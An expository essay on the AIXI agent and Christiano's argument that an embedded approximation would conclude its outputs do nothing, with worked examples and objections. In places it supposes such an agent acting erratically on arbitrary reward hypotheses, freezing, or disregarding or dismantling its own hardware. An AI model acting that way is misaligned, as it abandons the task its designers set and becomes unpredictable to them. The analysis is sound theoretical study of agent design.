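# Existential despair and self-reference in AIXI and other idealised agents

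## How AIXI works and where it places itself

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It has unlimited computing power, learns any computable environment, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter first set it out in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He built it from two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from 1964, predicts a stream of data by weighing every program that could have produced it. Sequential decision theory finds the best course of action for someone who already knows the probabilities. AIXI gets its probabilities from Solomonoff's theory and then plans with them. Nobody can run AIXI, but it serves as a reference point, and the textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) describes it as the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour.

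AIXI stands outside the world it acts on, but any real machine that approximated it would be part of that world. In "AIXI and Existential Despair", a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the researcher Paul Christiano argued that such a machine would come to believe that physics determines everything and that its own outputs have no effect. He called arriving at this belief "existential despair" and expected it to cause erratic behaviour. A related failure is paralysis, in which an agent takes no useful action, either because it finds no difference between its options or because it wrongly expects every alternative to be worse. Both terms describe what an agent computes and does, and don't imply that it feels anything.

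### One cycle

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes the agent and its environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited tape). The agent writes its actions on one shared tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes back on another. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access.

In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb. The environment returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ (a camera image, say) and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, for example, the reward can be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every other move. The cycles repeat until a last cycle $m$, called the horizon, and the agent does not plan beyond it.

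AIXI does not know which program runs the environment, so it considers all of them. Before acting, it feeds each candidate program the actions it has sent so far and compares the program's output with the percepts it received. It permanently discards any program that gets a percept wrong. Each remaining program has a weight that depends only on its length, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. For each available action, AIXI runs the remaining programs forward to the horizon, adds up the rewards each one delivers, and averages the totals by weight. It then sends the action with the highest average. It repeats this process after each new percept.

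Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits all of this into one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and $U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)$ is the string of percepts that program $q$ prints when it receives the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The length of $q$ in bits is $\ell(q)$. The innermost sum adds up the weights of all programs that turn this sequence of actions into this sequence of percepts. Because the first $k-1$ actions and percepts have already happened, the condition under the sum excludes every program that fails to reproduce the percepts received so far. The square bracket holds the total reward of the imagined future. Each sum over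 $o$ and $r$ averages over percepts that might arrive, each max picks the best action at that point, and the arg max at the front returns the action rather than its value. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent will choose $a_{k+1}$ after it has received $e_k$, and the best choice may depend on that percept.

The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ has a simple origin. Feed $U$ a tape of fair coin flips. The chance that the tape begins with one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, so the chance that the output begins with a string $x$ is

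$$\xi(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $x*$ stands for any string that starts with $x$. This is Solomonoff's universal prior. AIXI uses a version of it in which the programs also read actions. A program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight, but no computable world starts with zero, and the learning guarantees rest on that. Suppose that some computable distribution $\mu$ generates a binary sequence. Solomonoff proved that the expected squared gap between the predictions of $\xi$ and those of $\mu$, added up over all time, stays below roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. An infinite sum of squares can only stay finite if the gap shrinks to nothing.

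Strictly speaking, $\xi$ is a semimeasure. A semimeasure $\nu$ assigns a number to every string, with at most one for the empty string, such that $\nu(x)\ge\sum_a \nu(xa)$ for every string $x$, where $a$ ranges over the possible next symbols. For a probability measure, both inequalities are equalities. For $\xi$, the sum can be less than $\xi(x)$ because some programs print $x$ and then nothing more.

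### Three programs and two levers

In a simplified example, an agent has a left and a right lever, and only three programs could be its environment. Observations carry no information, so a percept is just a reward.

| Program | Length | Weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 4 | 4 |

With one pull remaining, the left lever scores 4 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) = 1.75. The right lever scores 0 + 10/8 + 4/16 = 1.5. AIXI pulls left. (The three weights add up to 7/16. Dividing by that gives proper expected rewards, 4 and about 3.4, but it cannot change which is larger, so the formula leaves the division out.)

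With two pulls remaining, AIXI pulls right first instead. Pulling left first scores 1.75 but provides no information, since all three programs give a reward of 4. The best second pull therefore scores 1.75 again, for a total of 3.5. Pulling right first scores only 1.5 but identifies the program. A reward of 0 leaves only A, and a left pull then adds 4 × 1/4 = 1. A reward of 10 leaves only B, and a second right pull adds 1.25. A reward of 4 leaves only C, and either lever adds 0.25. The total is 4.0. The formula contains no separate instruction to explore. Its alternating sums and maxima are enough to make AIXI give up immediate reward for information, at least when the horizon is long enough to use it.

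Under program C the levers make no difference, so it contributes the same 0.5 to the total for each opening move. Removing it lowers the totals to 3.0 and 3.5 but leaves the gap between them unchanged. A program whose percepts do not depend on the action raises every option's total equally, whatever its weight, and so does not affect the choice.

Now suppose the agent pulls right and gets 0. It will pull left next. The history "right, then left" is on-policy, meaning that it contains only actions the agent would choose, while "right, then right" is off-policy. AIXI has to assign values to off-policy histories to reject them, but it receives percepts only for the actions it takes. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that AIXI comes to predict its environment correctly for its own policy. This guarantee does not cover the percepts that other policies would have produced,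 so AIXI may never correct a wrong belief about a lever it never pulls.

### An action is an input

The table doesn't specify which lever the agent will pull. Each program takes the pull as input and returns a payment. The environments in AIXI's full class work the same way. The notation $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ means the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when it receives the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. Actions always stand to the right of the double bar because they are inputs, and $\nu$ assigns them no probability. The only constraint is that a percept cannot depend on later actions.

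Leike and Hutter warn that the double bar does not denote an ordinary conditional probability, since there is no joint distribution over actions and percepts behind it. In the table, program A gives probability 1 to a payment of 4 on the left lever and probability 1 to a payment of 0 on the right lever. If these were probabilities of whole histories, they would add up to 2 rather than 1. Turning A into a distribution over histories would also require a probability for each pull, which A's definition does not include.

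When AIXI evaluates an action, it writes the action on the program's input tape and reads what the program prints. It does not treat the action as evidence about which world it is in. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent should do so when something in the world influences both the choice and the outcome. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) represent this influence as a hidden state $s$ of the environment. The state affects the action $a$, which has probability $P(a\mid s)$, and the state and action together produce the percept $e$ with probability $P(e\mid s,a)$.

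Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it. It assigns a percept $e$ the probability $P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$, so the action $a$ counts as evidence about the hidden state $s$. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars into the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An EDT agent takes only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there.

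Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by what would happen if one intervened to set it. The probability of percept $e$ is then $P(e\mid do(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$, where $a$ is the action and $s$ is the hidden state. The *do* operator cuts the link from the hidden state to the action, so choosing an action does not change beliefs about the hidden state. In Newcomb's problem, CDT takes both boxes because the choice cannot change their contents. That seems an expensive mistake, but in other cases evidential decision theory (EDT) seems to be the one that errs. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. EDT recommends against stroking a kitten because stroking it is evidence of infection, while CDT recommends stroking it because doing so does not cause infection.

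AIXI needs neither rule because its environments already specify the probability of each percept for each action. Its calculation still has the same form as the causal one. The unknown program $q$ serves as the hidden state, and the weight on $q$ stays the same whichever action AIXI is considering. The embedded agents that Everitt and colleagues define, including the causal ones, all treat their own past actions as evidence about the hidden state, whereas AIXI treats its past actions only as the conditions under which it received its percepts.

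In the lever example, this can change which lever the agent pulls. Suppose that programs A, B and C also predicted the agent's pull, giving right a probability of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 respectively. With one pull remaining, AIXI ignores these numbers and pulls left, as before. An evidential agent reasons that if it pulls right, it is probably in B. Its weights for A, B and C become 0.025, 0.1125 and about 0.031, which raises the expected payment of the right lever from about 3.4 to about 7.4, so it pulls right. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study an agent of roughly this evidential kind, which applies the universal prior to actions and percepts together. They contrast it with the "explicitly causal" mixture that AIXI uses.

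### Outside the world, and outside the hypothesis class

Dualism is the assumption that the agent's computation lies outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating him. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the same comparison to contrast two agents. Alexei plays a video game and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is made of the same material as everything else in that environment, and which action she takes is one more fact about it.

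For AIXI there is also a mathematical barrier to being Emmy. Its hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it gives non-zero prior probability, contains everything that a program can compute, or at least approximate from below with ever larger values, but AIXI itself is not computable. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing an adversarial environment. Suppose some program did compute AIXI's choices. Then another program could simulate it and act as an environment that gives reward 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight $w$, perhaps $2^{-1000}$. In this environment AIXI always receives 0. Since it learns to predict correctly on-policy, its estimate of its own future reward sinks towards 0 and eventually falls below $w$. But the adversarial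 environment has predicted every percept perfectly, so its weight has not gone down, and it still gives full reward after any deviation. A deviating policy is therefore worth at least $w$, which is more than AIXI's own policy is worth. This contradicts the definition of AIXI's policy as the best one, so no program computes AIXI's choices.

It took longer to establish how incomputable AIXI is. In 2012, Hutter described its actions as limit-computable, meaning that some program could keep revising its guess and eventually settle on the right answer, though no one could tell when it had settled. Three years later, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI, as usually defined for an infinite horizon, is not limit-computable. One reason is that two actions can have exactly the same value. Either will then do, but establishing that they are exactly equal is harder than finding the larger of two unequal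 values. Another reason is that the usual definition of value counts only the rewards in histories that never end. A version of AIXI that uses a different definition of value, and accepts actions within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best, can be limit-computable.

AIXI is thus harder to compute than any hypothesis it can consider. A world that contains AIXI is not computable, so no program in AIXI's hypothesis class describes it exactly. The same is true of a world that contains a second AIXI, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses to explain why the theory breaks down among equally powerful agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still lists both gaps as shortcomings of the original framework, though it credits recent work with an extension that addresses them.

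A computable approximation is in a different position, but it matters which one. Hutter's bounded version, AIXI*tl*, outperforms every agent whose program has at most $l$ bits and takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, but its computing time is of the order $t\cdot 2^l$. For $l=100$, the second factor is already about $10^{30}$. The versions that do run are much more modest. MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the class of all programs with a family of small predictive models borrowed from data compression, and replaces the full search over futures with random sampling. Hutter reports that it learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Models of that size are too small to contain a description of the computer they run on, so an agent that uses them is unlikely to form views about its own place in physics.

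An approximation of AIXI strong enough to learn physics in detail would still be computable. If the laws of physics are computable too, then a program that simulates the whole world, including the machine, belongs to the class of computable environments, and the machine can at least approach it as a hypothesis. Incomputability therefore no longer excludes the agent from its own hypothesis class, as it did for AIXI. The machine is still dualist, because dualism comes from the decision rule and not from incomputability. It evaluates an action by writing it on a program's input tape, as if from outside, but a program that simulates the whole world already computes what the machine will do and so doesn't need that input.

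## The argument that AIXI would conclude its choices do nothing

Christiano's *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), posted on 8 December 2011 (GreaterWrong, 2011), discusses a machine that approximates AIXI well enough to learn physics and runs on a computer that obeys the physics it learns. People on LessWrong had already noticed that such a machine might break itself up for spare parts or fail to recognise itself in a mirror. Christiano thought these faults mild compared with existential despair, which he expected to follow once the machine adopted the "reductionist" view that physical law alone produces its outputs. He did not object to AIXI in the setting Hutter designed it for.

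The argument has five premises:

1. The machine can learn a physical description of the world that includes its own computer.
2. A program that only runs physics predicts the machine's percepts exactly as well as a program in which the machine's outputs control something.
3. The program that only runs physics is much shorter.
4. A program that runs physics and makes an arbitrary exception for one particular output is only slightly longer than that.
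5. AIXI chooses by comparing what each program returns for different outputs, so a program that ignores outputs has no effect on the choice.

If all five hold, the arbitrary exceptions decide what the machine does.

### The box and its two wires

The machine sits in an indestructible box. An input wire, W1, brings it signals from the world, and an output wire, W2, carries its decisions out. Since the machine cannot damage itself, any failure must come from its beliefs about the wires.

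Christiano then assumes that the universe has simple laws and a simple starting state, and that the machine can infer both. Given a complete description of the universe, another 10,000 bits are enough to define the signals on the two wires by specifying where the wires are, when to read the voltage on W1 and when to set the voltage on W2. A real machine would have only a rough model of its surroundings, with many more details to fill in and some unpredictability left over. He expects the same problem in that case for the same reasons, but the simple universe is easier to reason about formally.

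He also begins by assuming that the machine performs Solomonoff induction perfectly. No physical computer could do this, and strictly speaking the assumption is inconsistent, because no program can exactly describe a world that contains an incomputable machine. This idealised version of the argument is best read as a guide to what a very good approximation would do. He deals with the limits of approximations separately.

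### Three models of the same wires

Christiano describes three environment programs that the machine might arrive at.

**Model 1** simulates the universe, including the machine's own circuits. In each cycle it finds W2 in the simulation, sets the voltage there to match the output it has just received, runs the physics forward, and reads the next percept off W1. A designer would want the machine to learn this model, since in it the machine's outputs control W2.

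**Model 2** simulates the same universe and reads the same percepts from W1, but it never interferes with W2, where the simulated circuits produce a voltage just as the real circuits do. The program receives the machine's outputs, as all environment programs do, but ignores them.

**Model 3** works like Model 2, but it also records the outputs it receives. If they ever contain the string 0011011000111010100, it puts a large reward into the next percept. Christiano made the example silly on purpose, and any other string would work as well.

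To compare the three, suppose W2 controls a lamp and W1 comes from a camera pointed at the lamp. An output of 1 lights the lamp for one cycle, and an output of 0 leaves it dark. So far the machine has output 1, 0, 0, 1.

| | Fed the real outputs: 1, 0, 0, 1 | Fed other outputs: 1, 0, 0, 0 | Fed the special string next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | on, off, off, on | on, off, off, off | The lamp flashes the string, with no bonus |
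| Model 2 | on, off, off, on | on, off, off, on | The lamp follows the circuits, with no bonus |
| Model 3 | on, off, off, on | on, off, off, on | The lamp follows the circuits, then a large reward arrives |

The machine can compare only the first column with what its camera shows, and the three models agree on that column. More experience will not help it distinguish Model 1 from Model 2 either. To tell them apart, the machine would have to output a 0 in a cycle when its circuits put a 1 on W2. That can't happen while the hardware works, because the machine's outputs are whatever its circuits put on the wire. If it decides to output a 0, its circuits computed that decision and Model 2 predicted it. Model 3 differs from Model 2 only if the machine produces the string, which it has not yet done. If it does and no reward follows, it can discard Model 3.

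AIXI's prior does not separate such models either. Under Wyeth and Hutter's definition, a program keeps its weight as long as it prints the right percepts for the actions the agent actually took, regardless of what it would have printed for other actions. But AIXI picks its next action by running the surviving programs on several possible actions, only one of which it will take. Two models can therefore have identical predictive records but lead AIXI to behave quite differently. Christiano is right to call this "just straightforward symbol pushing from the definition of AIXI".

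### What the 10,000 bits do to the odds

Since the three models fit the data equally well, only their lengths can separate them. By Christiano's stipulation Model 1 is about 10,000 bits longer than Model 2. Each bit halves a program's weight, so the odds in favour of Model 2 are

$$2^{10{,}000} \approx 2\times 10^{3010} \text{ to } 1.$$

For comparison, the observable universe contains something like $10^{80}$ atoms. Almost all of the machine's belief goes to Model 2 and its close variants.

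"My outputs control the wire" is short in English but takes a lot of code to express, because the program has to express it in terms of the physics it simulates. It has to pick W2 out from everything else in the universe, specify which physical state of the wire counts as a 1, and force the wire into that state at the right moments without changing anything around it. This extra code does not improve any prediction, because the simulated circuits had already set the wire to the correct voltage.

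Model 3's extra clause needs none of this. The program already receives the outputs, so it only has to compare them with a stored string and change a reward. In an ordinary programming language that is one "if" statement. Suppose it costs 100 bits, 19 of them for the string itself. Model 3 then trails Model 2 by a factor of $2^{100}$, about $1.3\times10^{30}$, and a machine that only wanted good predictions could forget about it. Against Model 1, though, the odds are

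$$2^{10{,}000-100} = 2^{9{,}900} \approx 1.6\times10^{2980} \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of the silly model.

The figure of 10,000 is an assumption. When a reader questioned it, Christiano replied that he had "smuggled in by hypothesis" the number of bits needed to connect the outputs to W2, and that he thought the figure was extremely generous to Model 1. The post introduces the figure as covering both wires, but Model 2 also has to locate W1, so the difference between the models should be smaller than 10,000. Another reader asked how many bits it takes to locate W2 once the program has located W1. Christiano agreed that the number was probably a good deal lower, but thought it was still large enough for the argument.

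The arithmetic supports him there. If the difference is only 1,000 bits, Model 3 still leads Model 1 by a factor of $2^{900}$, or about $10^{271}$. The argument requires only that connecting the outputs to the wire takes clearly more bits than writing an arbitrary exception. It would fail if the connection took about as many bits as an "if" statement, or fewer, and later critics say that this is true under AIXI's definition.

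### From no effect to erratic behaviour

One might expect the machine to stop caring about its outputs as soon as Model 2 takes nearly all of the weight. AIXI's rule doesn't work that way. Take two fixed plans, $a$ and $b$, each a complete sequence of future outputs, and let $R_p(a)$ be the total reward that program $p$ delivers under plan $a$. The difference in value between the plans is

$$V(a)-V(b)=\sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)}\,\bigl[R_p(a)-R_p(b)\bigr],$$

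where the sum runs over the programs that fit the history so far. Model 2 returns the same percepts for both plans, so its bracket is zero. Like program C in the lever example, it drops out of the choice however large its weight.

Christiano considers whether this might make the machine behave well. It would, "for a surprising reason", if Model 1 were the only other program that mattered, because Model 1 would then determine every choice, even if Model 1 were very improbable. But a great many other programs are longer than Model 2 and shorter than Model 1, and their brackets are not zero.

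If Model 2 has weight 1, Model 3 has weight about $2^{-100}$ and Model 1 about $2^{-10{,}000}$. Suppose plan $a$ does something useful in the world and earns 1,000 more units of reward than plan $b$ under Model 1. Plan $b$ does nothing useful but contains the special string, which earns it one extra unit under Model 3. Weighted by the models, plan $a$'s advantage is $1{,}000\times2^{-10{,}000}$, or roughly $2^{-9{,}990}$, while plan $b$'s is about $2^{-100}$. Plan $b$'s advantage is larger by a factor of about $2^{9{,}890}$, and no benefit the machine could plausibly bring about in the real world would make up for that.

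So the machine outputs the string, receives no reward, and discards Model 3. It then turns to what Christiano calls Model 4, which has the same form but a different string. He means this sequence only as a simplified illustration of the failure. In practice, many such programs would influence each decision at once, some of them with complicated effects.

There are far too many strings for the machine to try them all and settle on Model 1. An exception with a 100-bit string might add 200 bits to a program's length, so each of these programs still outweighs Model 1 by $2^{9{,}800}$. There are about $10^{30}$ strings of that length. A machine that output a billion bits per second would need at least 40 trillion years to produce them all, about 3,000 times the age of the universe. Exceptions can also depend on the date. A program that rewards a 1 in some particular cycle in the distant future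 can be quite short, and the machine cannot test it until that cycle comes.

Christiano mentions and rejects another way out, which is that the strange models might cancel. For any program that rewards a string, there is another that punishes it. He compares this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. A standard reply is that some other god might punish the believer. Christiano accepts that the strange models might all cancel and "add up to normality", but finds this "outlandishly unlikely". For Model 1 to settle the choice, whatever is left after the cancelling has to be smaller than Model 1's own contribution. By his numbers, exceptions as heavy as Model 3 would therefore have to balance to within about one part in $2^{9{,}900}$. He doesn't prove that they don't, and at least one reader thought that the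 natural pairing of rewards with punishments would make them balance.

Christiano predicts erratic behaviour in his post, but in a reply to a reader he writes that an agent with a model that ignores its outputs would "go catatonic" if it relied on causal control. The second prediction is right for an agent that gives weight only to Model 2. All of its options then have exactly the same value, and AIXI's formula does not determine which it picks. That depends on how the programmer chose to break ties. If the code takes the first option on the list, the machine might output 0 for ever, which is a form of paralysis.

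AIXI itself would not find all of its options exactly tied, because every program that fits the history keeps some positive weight, and even a weight of $2^{-100}$ is enough to break an exact tie. Its erratic behaviour comes from whatever breaks the tie. A physical machine might or might not find its options tied, depending on how it handles small weights. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits, so adding a term of size $10^{-30}$ to a total near 1 leaves the total unchanged. A machine that computed its values this way would find all of its options tied, while one that handled small weights more carefully would start searching for magic strings. Both would hold the belief that Christiano calls existential despair.

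A machine that somehow accepted Model 1 would avoid both outcomes and act on the world as intended. But it would also assume that W2 matches its outputs whatever happens to its computer, so it would see no reason to protect the computer. A machine unsure between Model 1 and Model 2 would have the same problem, because Model 2 would not affect its choices and it would act exactly as if it were certain of Model 1.

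The problem comes from combining the reductionist belief with a rule that rates an output by feeding it into a program that ignores outputs. The belief alone doesn't cause it, since plenty of people think that physics determines what they do and still make sensible choices. Christiano looked to timeless decision theory for a better rule.

### A machine that can only approximate

An approximation to AIXI cannot search through all programs, so it may never find the shortest one that fits its history. Christiano assumes that it will find some rough version of Model 1 or Model 2, since a machine that found neither would perform badly for other reasons. A rough version is enough to lead it to conclude that its choices do nothing. Humans don't know the final laws of physics or the initial state of the universe, but they know enough to support the view that brains follow physical law.

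The machine's limits might still protect it. It is part of the universe and cannot simulate the whole of it, so it can never confirm that Model 2 is right about everything. Model 1 is much easier to check. If the machine can see the state of W2, it can test Model 1's prediction for a bit on that wire by looking up what it output in that cycle. Testing Model 2's prediction for the same bit would require the machine to simulate its own circuits, which it has time to do for only a few bits.

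A lot then depends on how the machine treats the bits it could not check. It might multiply each model's probability by the chance that the model would get all of its unchecked bits right. If it treats each unchecked bit as a coin flip, each one halves the model's weight. Model 2 starts with an advantage of 10,000 bits, so the two models have equal weight when Model 2 has 10,000 more unchecked bits than Model 1. Beyond that point, Model 1 has more weight. Model 3 also falls behind Model 1, because it relies on the same simulation of the circuits as Model 2. The machine would now behave sensibly because it had failed to work out where its own outputs come from.

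There is some logic to treating the bits this way, because the machine does not know in advance what input Model 1 will receive. If the input were truly random, a fixed program such as Model 2 would have zero probability of matching it forever. A machine that reasons like this could assign probability zero to the two models always agreeing, and no amount of evidence could raise that probability. However long the models agreed, the machine would have to attribute their agreement to an increasingly unlikely run of coincidences.

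Christiano considers it very fragile to expect an AI to behave correctly because it fails to realise something, and he gives three reasons to think the AI would probably realise it anyway.

A good method of inference is unlikely to make this mistake, because it would then make the same mistake about other things. For example, a machine that knows arithmetic might watch a pocket calculator but have time to check only a few of the answers. If it treated each unchecked answer as a lucky guess, its confidence that the calculator works would fall towards zero as the answers accumulated, even though it had never seen an error. Christiano says that any "sane" AI should be able to give some constant probability to the hypothesis that a model captures the output exactly. If that constant is as low as 1%, Model 2 loses fewer than seven bits of its 10,000-bit advantage, and it loses them only once.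 He suspects that the difficulty may be connected to deeper problems with approximating Solomonoff induction. In the discussion under the post, he uses himself as an example. He can't simulate himself or anyone else, but he still believes that human behaviour follows from physical law and that his own actions have no special place in the shortest description of the world. He admits that he may be able to believe this only because he is more introspective than AIXI.

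The machine may also be able to observe its own hardware, such as the transistor that drives W2. Model 1 overrides only the wire, so it has to predict the transistor as Model 2 does, by running the physics of the circuits. If the transistor is about to put a 1 on the wire, physics already implies that the wire will carry a 1. Model 1 can therefore predict both observations correctly only when Model 2 does too, and it loses its advantage for that bit. It keeps the advantage only for bits where the machine sees the wire but not what drives it, and those may be rare. Christiano thinks that seeing its own computation could be enough to force the machine into the reductionist model. He allows that a more complicated model, in which the outputs affect the world in a subtler way, might do better than Model 1 here, and that a full answer would depend on the details of the machine's inference and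 what it can observe. A machine that cannot see inside its own box might still encounter other computers of the same design. It would have to use approximate physics to predict them, and the same approximate physics would apply to itself.

The remaining reason is that the part of the machine that does the approximating might save time by using the fact that an algorithm produces the machine's outputs. Christiano means this as a computational shortcut, not a belief about the world, but it would lead the machine to give some positive probability to Models 1 and 2 being equivalent. Even a very small probability would be enough. Suppose the machine starts at one in a million and assumes that models that are not equivalent have a 50% chance of agreeing on each bit. After 20 matching bits the odds are about even, and after 40 they are about a million to one in favour of equivalence. The machine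 can check Model 2 that many times even if it has no time for thousands of checks. Once it accepts that the two models are equivalent, each bit that confirms Model 1 confirms Model 2 just as much, and Model 2 is still 10,000 bits shorter.

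## Objections to the argument and how they fare

Readers disputed Christiano's argument in the comments under *AIXI and Existential Despair*, and the AIXI researcher Cole Wyeth took it up again in 2025. The weakest objection misreads Model 2, which describes a working output wire whose voltage comes from the simulated circuits. Christiano wrote that Models 1 and 2 both predict perfectly, and a commenter replied that they cannot, since Model 1 is right only while the wire is intact and Model 2 only once someone has cut it.

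### Whether the weight of Model 2 matters

Model 2, the program that runs physics and ignores the machine's outputs, adds the same amount to the value of every option. One reader therefore asked why its probability matters, arguing that only the relative weights of programs that respond to the outputs should affect the choice. Christiano replied that Model 3, which is Model 2 plus a reward for one silly string, does respond to the outputs and is only slightly longer than Model 2. He considered arbitrary behaviour "basically guaranteed" if Model 2 outweighs Model 1, in which the outputs control the wire. The reader was not satisfied and suggested excluding all programs that ignore the outputs from the hypothesis class, since that would hardly change the decision rule.

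The proposal would change nothing, because it deletes a term that was already zero in every comparison and keeps Model 3, along with every other program that ignores the outputs on all but one occasion. The reader was right that Model 2's weight has no direct effect. The weight matters indirectly because Model 3 contains all of Model 2, so any evidence against Model 2 would reduce Model 3's weight by the same factor.

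The objection does help to show what is peculiar about a machine inside its own world, because arbitrary exceptions exist for every hypothesis. When AIXI learns chess, one of the programs it considers models ordinary chess but gives a bonus reward for some odd sequence of moves. If that exception adds 100 bits, the program has $2^{-100}$ of the weight of ordinary chess, and the bonus would have to be about $10^{30}$ times the normal reward to affect the agent's choice. In Christiano's case the exception also adds 100 bits, but to a program 10,000 bits shorter than the one that describes the agent's real influence. The program with the exception is therefore still 9,900 bits shorter and has $2^{9900}$ times the weight.

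### Rewards and punishments in pairs

Another reader expected the exceptions to cancel, because each program that rewards the machine for outputting a string seems to have an equally long counterpart that subtracts the same amount. The machine cannot separate the two by experience, since it discards both if it outputs the string and nothing happens.

Wyeth (2025), in *Responses to ~all criticisms of AIXI*, similarly writes that "nihilistic" considerations would probably cancel out, and treats this as the baseline for any agent that thinks its actions might or might not matter. This is plainly right for Model 2, which contributes zero to any comparison. It is less clear for Model 3 and its punishing twin, whose nonzero contributions would have to balance.

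Suppose that each twin has a weight of $2^{-100}$, and that one adds a unit of reward while the other takes a unit away. They cancel exactly. Now make the punishing twin one bit longer, perhaps because the universal machine needs an extra bit to encode subtraction. What remains is

$$2^{-100}-2^{-101}=2^{-101}$$

in favour of the string. In the earlier example, Model 1's preference for the useful plan was worth about $2^{-9{,}990}$, so the remainder is still larger by a factor of about $2^{9{,}889}$. Cancelling half of the exceptions' effect makes no practical difference, and neither would cancelling 99.9999% of it.

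Whether the twins are equally long depends on which universal machine defines program length. This choice matters little for pure prediction, because it changes the error bounds only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that nobody has a comparable result for AIXI, and they describe universal machines that make it misbehave drastically. A designer might try to pick a machine that treats reward and punishment alike, for instance one on which the first bit of a program flips the sign of every reward. Every program would then have an equally long mirror image. But the mirror image of Model 3 flips the rewards AIXI has already received as well as the promised one. Unless the past rewards were all zero, this mirror image contradicts what AIXI has observed, so AIXI discards it. Cancelling requires the much stronger condition that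 each clause about the future has an equally long opposite that leaves the past unchanged.

Bounded rewards also upset the balance. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the machine has been receiving 0.9 per cycle. A program can then predict a gain of at most 0.1 for a string, but a loss of up to 0.9. If the programs predicting the largest gain and the largest loss each have weight $2^{-100}$, their contributions add up to $-0.8\times2^{-100}$, so the machine avoids the string. If it had been receiving 0.2, the sum would be $+0.6\times2^{-100}$ and it would seek the string out. The contributions cancel only if the machine has been receiving 0.5.

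This bias doesn't cancel out when AIXI compares one string with another, because some strings take fewer bits to specify than others. A program can specify a thousand zeros much more briefly than the results of a thousand coin flips. A well-rewarded machine would therefore tend to avoid simple patterns, and a badly rewarded one would tend to produce them. Capping rewards at 1 doesn't solve the problem for Model 1 either. One plan can then gain at most one unit per cycle over another, so under Model 1 it would need a horizon of roughly $2^{9{,}900}$ cycles to outweigh a single exception of this size.

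Wyeth's post also records a related dispute over the assumption that strange hypotheses cancel. Christiano has argued that the universal prior may be "malign" because some short programs produce whole universes whose inhabitants might run simulations to influence anyone who predicts with that prior. Wyeth answered, among other things, that different simulators would intervene at different points and in different directions. A commenter replied that a predictor would have every reason to work out the distribution of these interventions instead of assuming that they cancel. Wyeth has since come to regard the malign-prior argument as plausible. That is a reason not to take it for granted that Model 3 and its relatives cancel, though it doesn't tell us how they add up. For Christiano's argument to fail here, the cancelling would have to be almost perfect, and neither Wyeth nor the earlier reader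 gives a reason to expect that from AIXI's prior.

### How many bits it takes to find the output wire

Christiano's premise that Model 2 is much shorter than Model 1 depends on how many extra bits a program needs to connect the outputs to the wire W2 once it has located the input wire W1. He conceded that the number was probably well below 10,000. The reader who pressed him on this suggested that a program could describe the AIXI algorithm and then look for a place in the simulated universe that would respond to different signals on W1 as AIXI would. Christiano thought the program might not even need the description of AIXI, because it is already given the machine's outputs.

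His remark about free outputs suggests an even simpler search. The program could compare the voltages near W1 with the outputs it has received so far and pick the place where they match. If there are $10^{24}$ candidate places nearby, about a hundred outputs should be enough to single one out. Alternatively, the program could specify the position of W2 relative to W1 in about 80 bits. Model 2 already contains a definition of voltage for reading W1, and Model 1 could reuse it for writing to W2.

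The same outputs also appear in the machine's memory, in the transistor that drives the wire, and perhaps in a log file. A program that took control of the log file would match the record perfectly, but under that program the machine's outputs would change only the log. A program that controls the wire also has to specify how to force a new voltage onto it without disturbing the physics around it. Even so, a total of a few hundred bits doesn't seem absurd.

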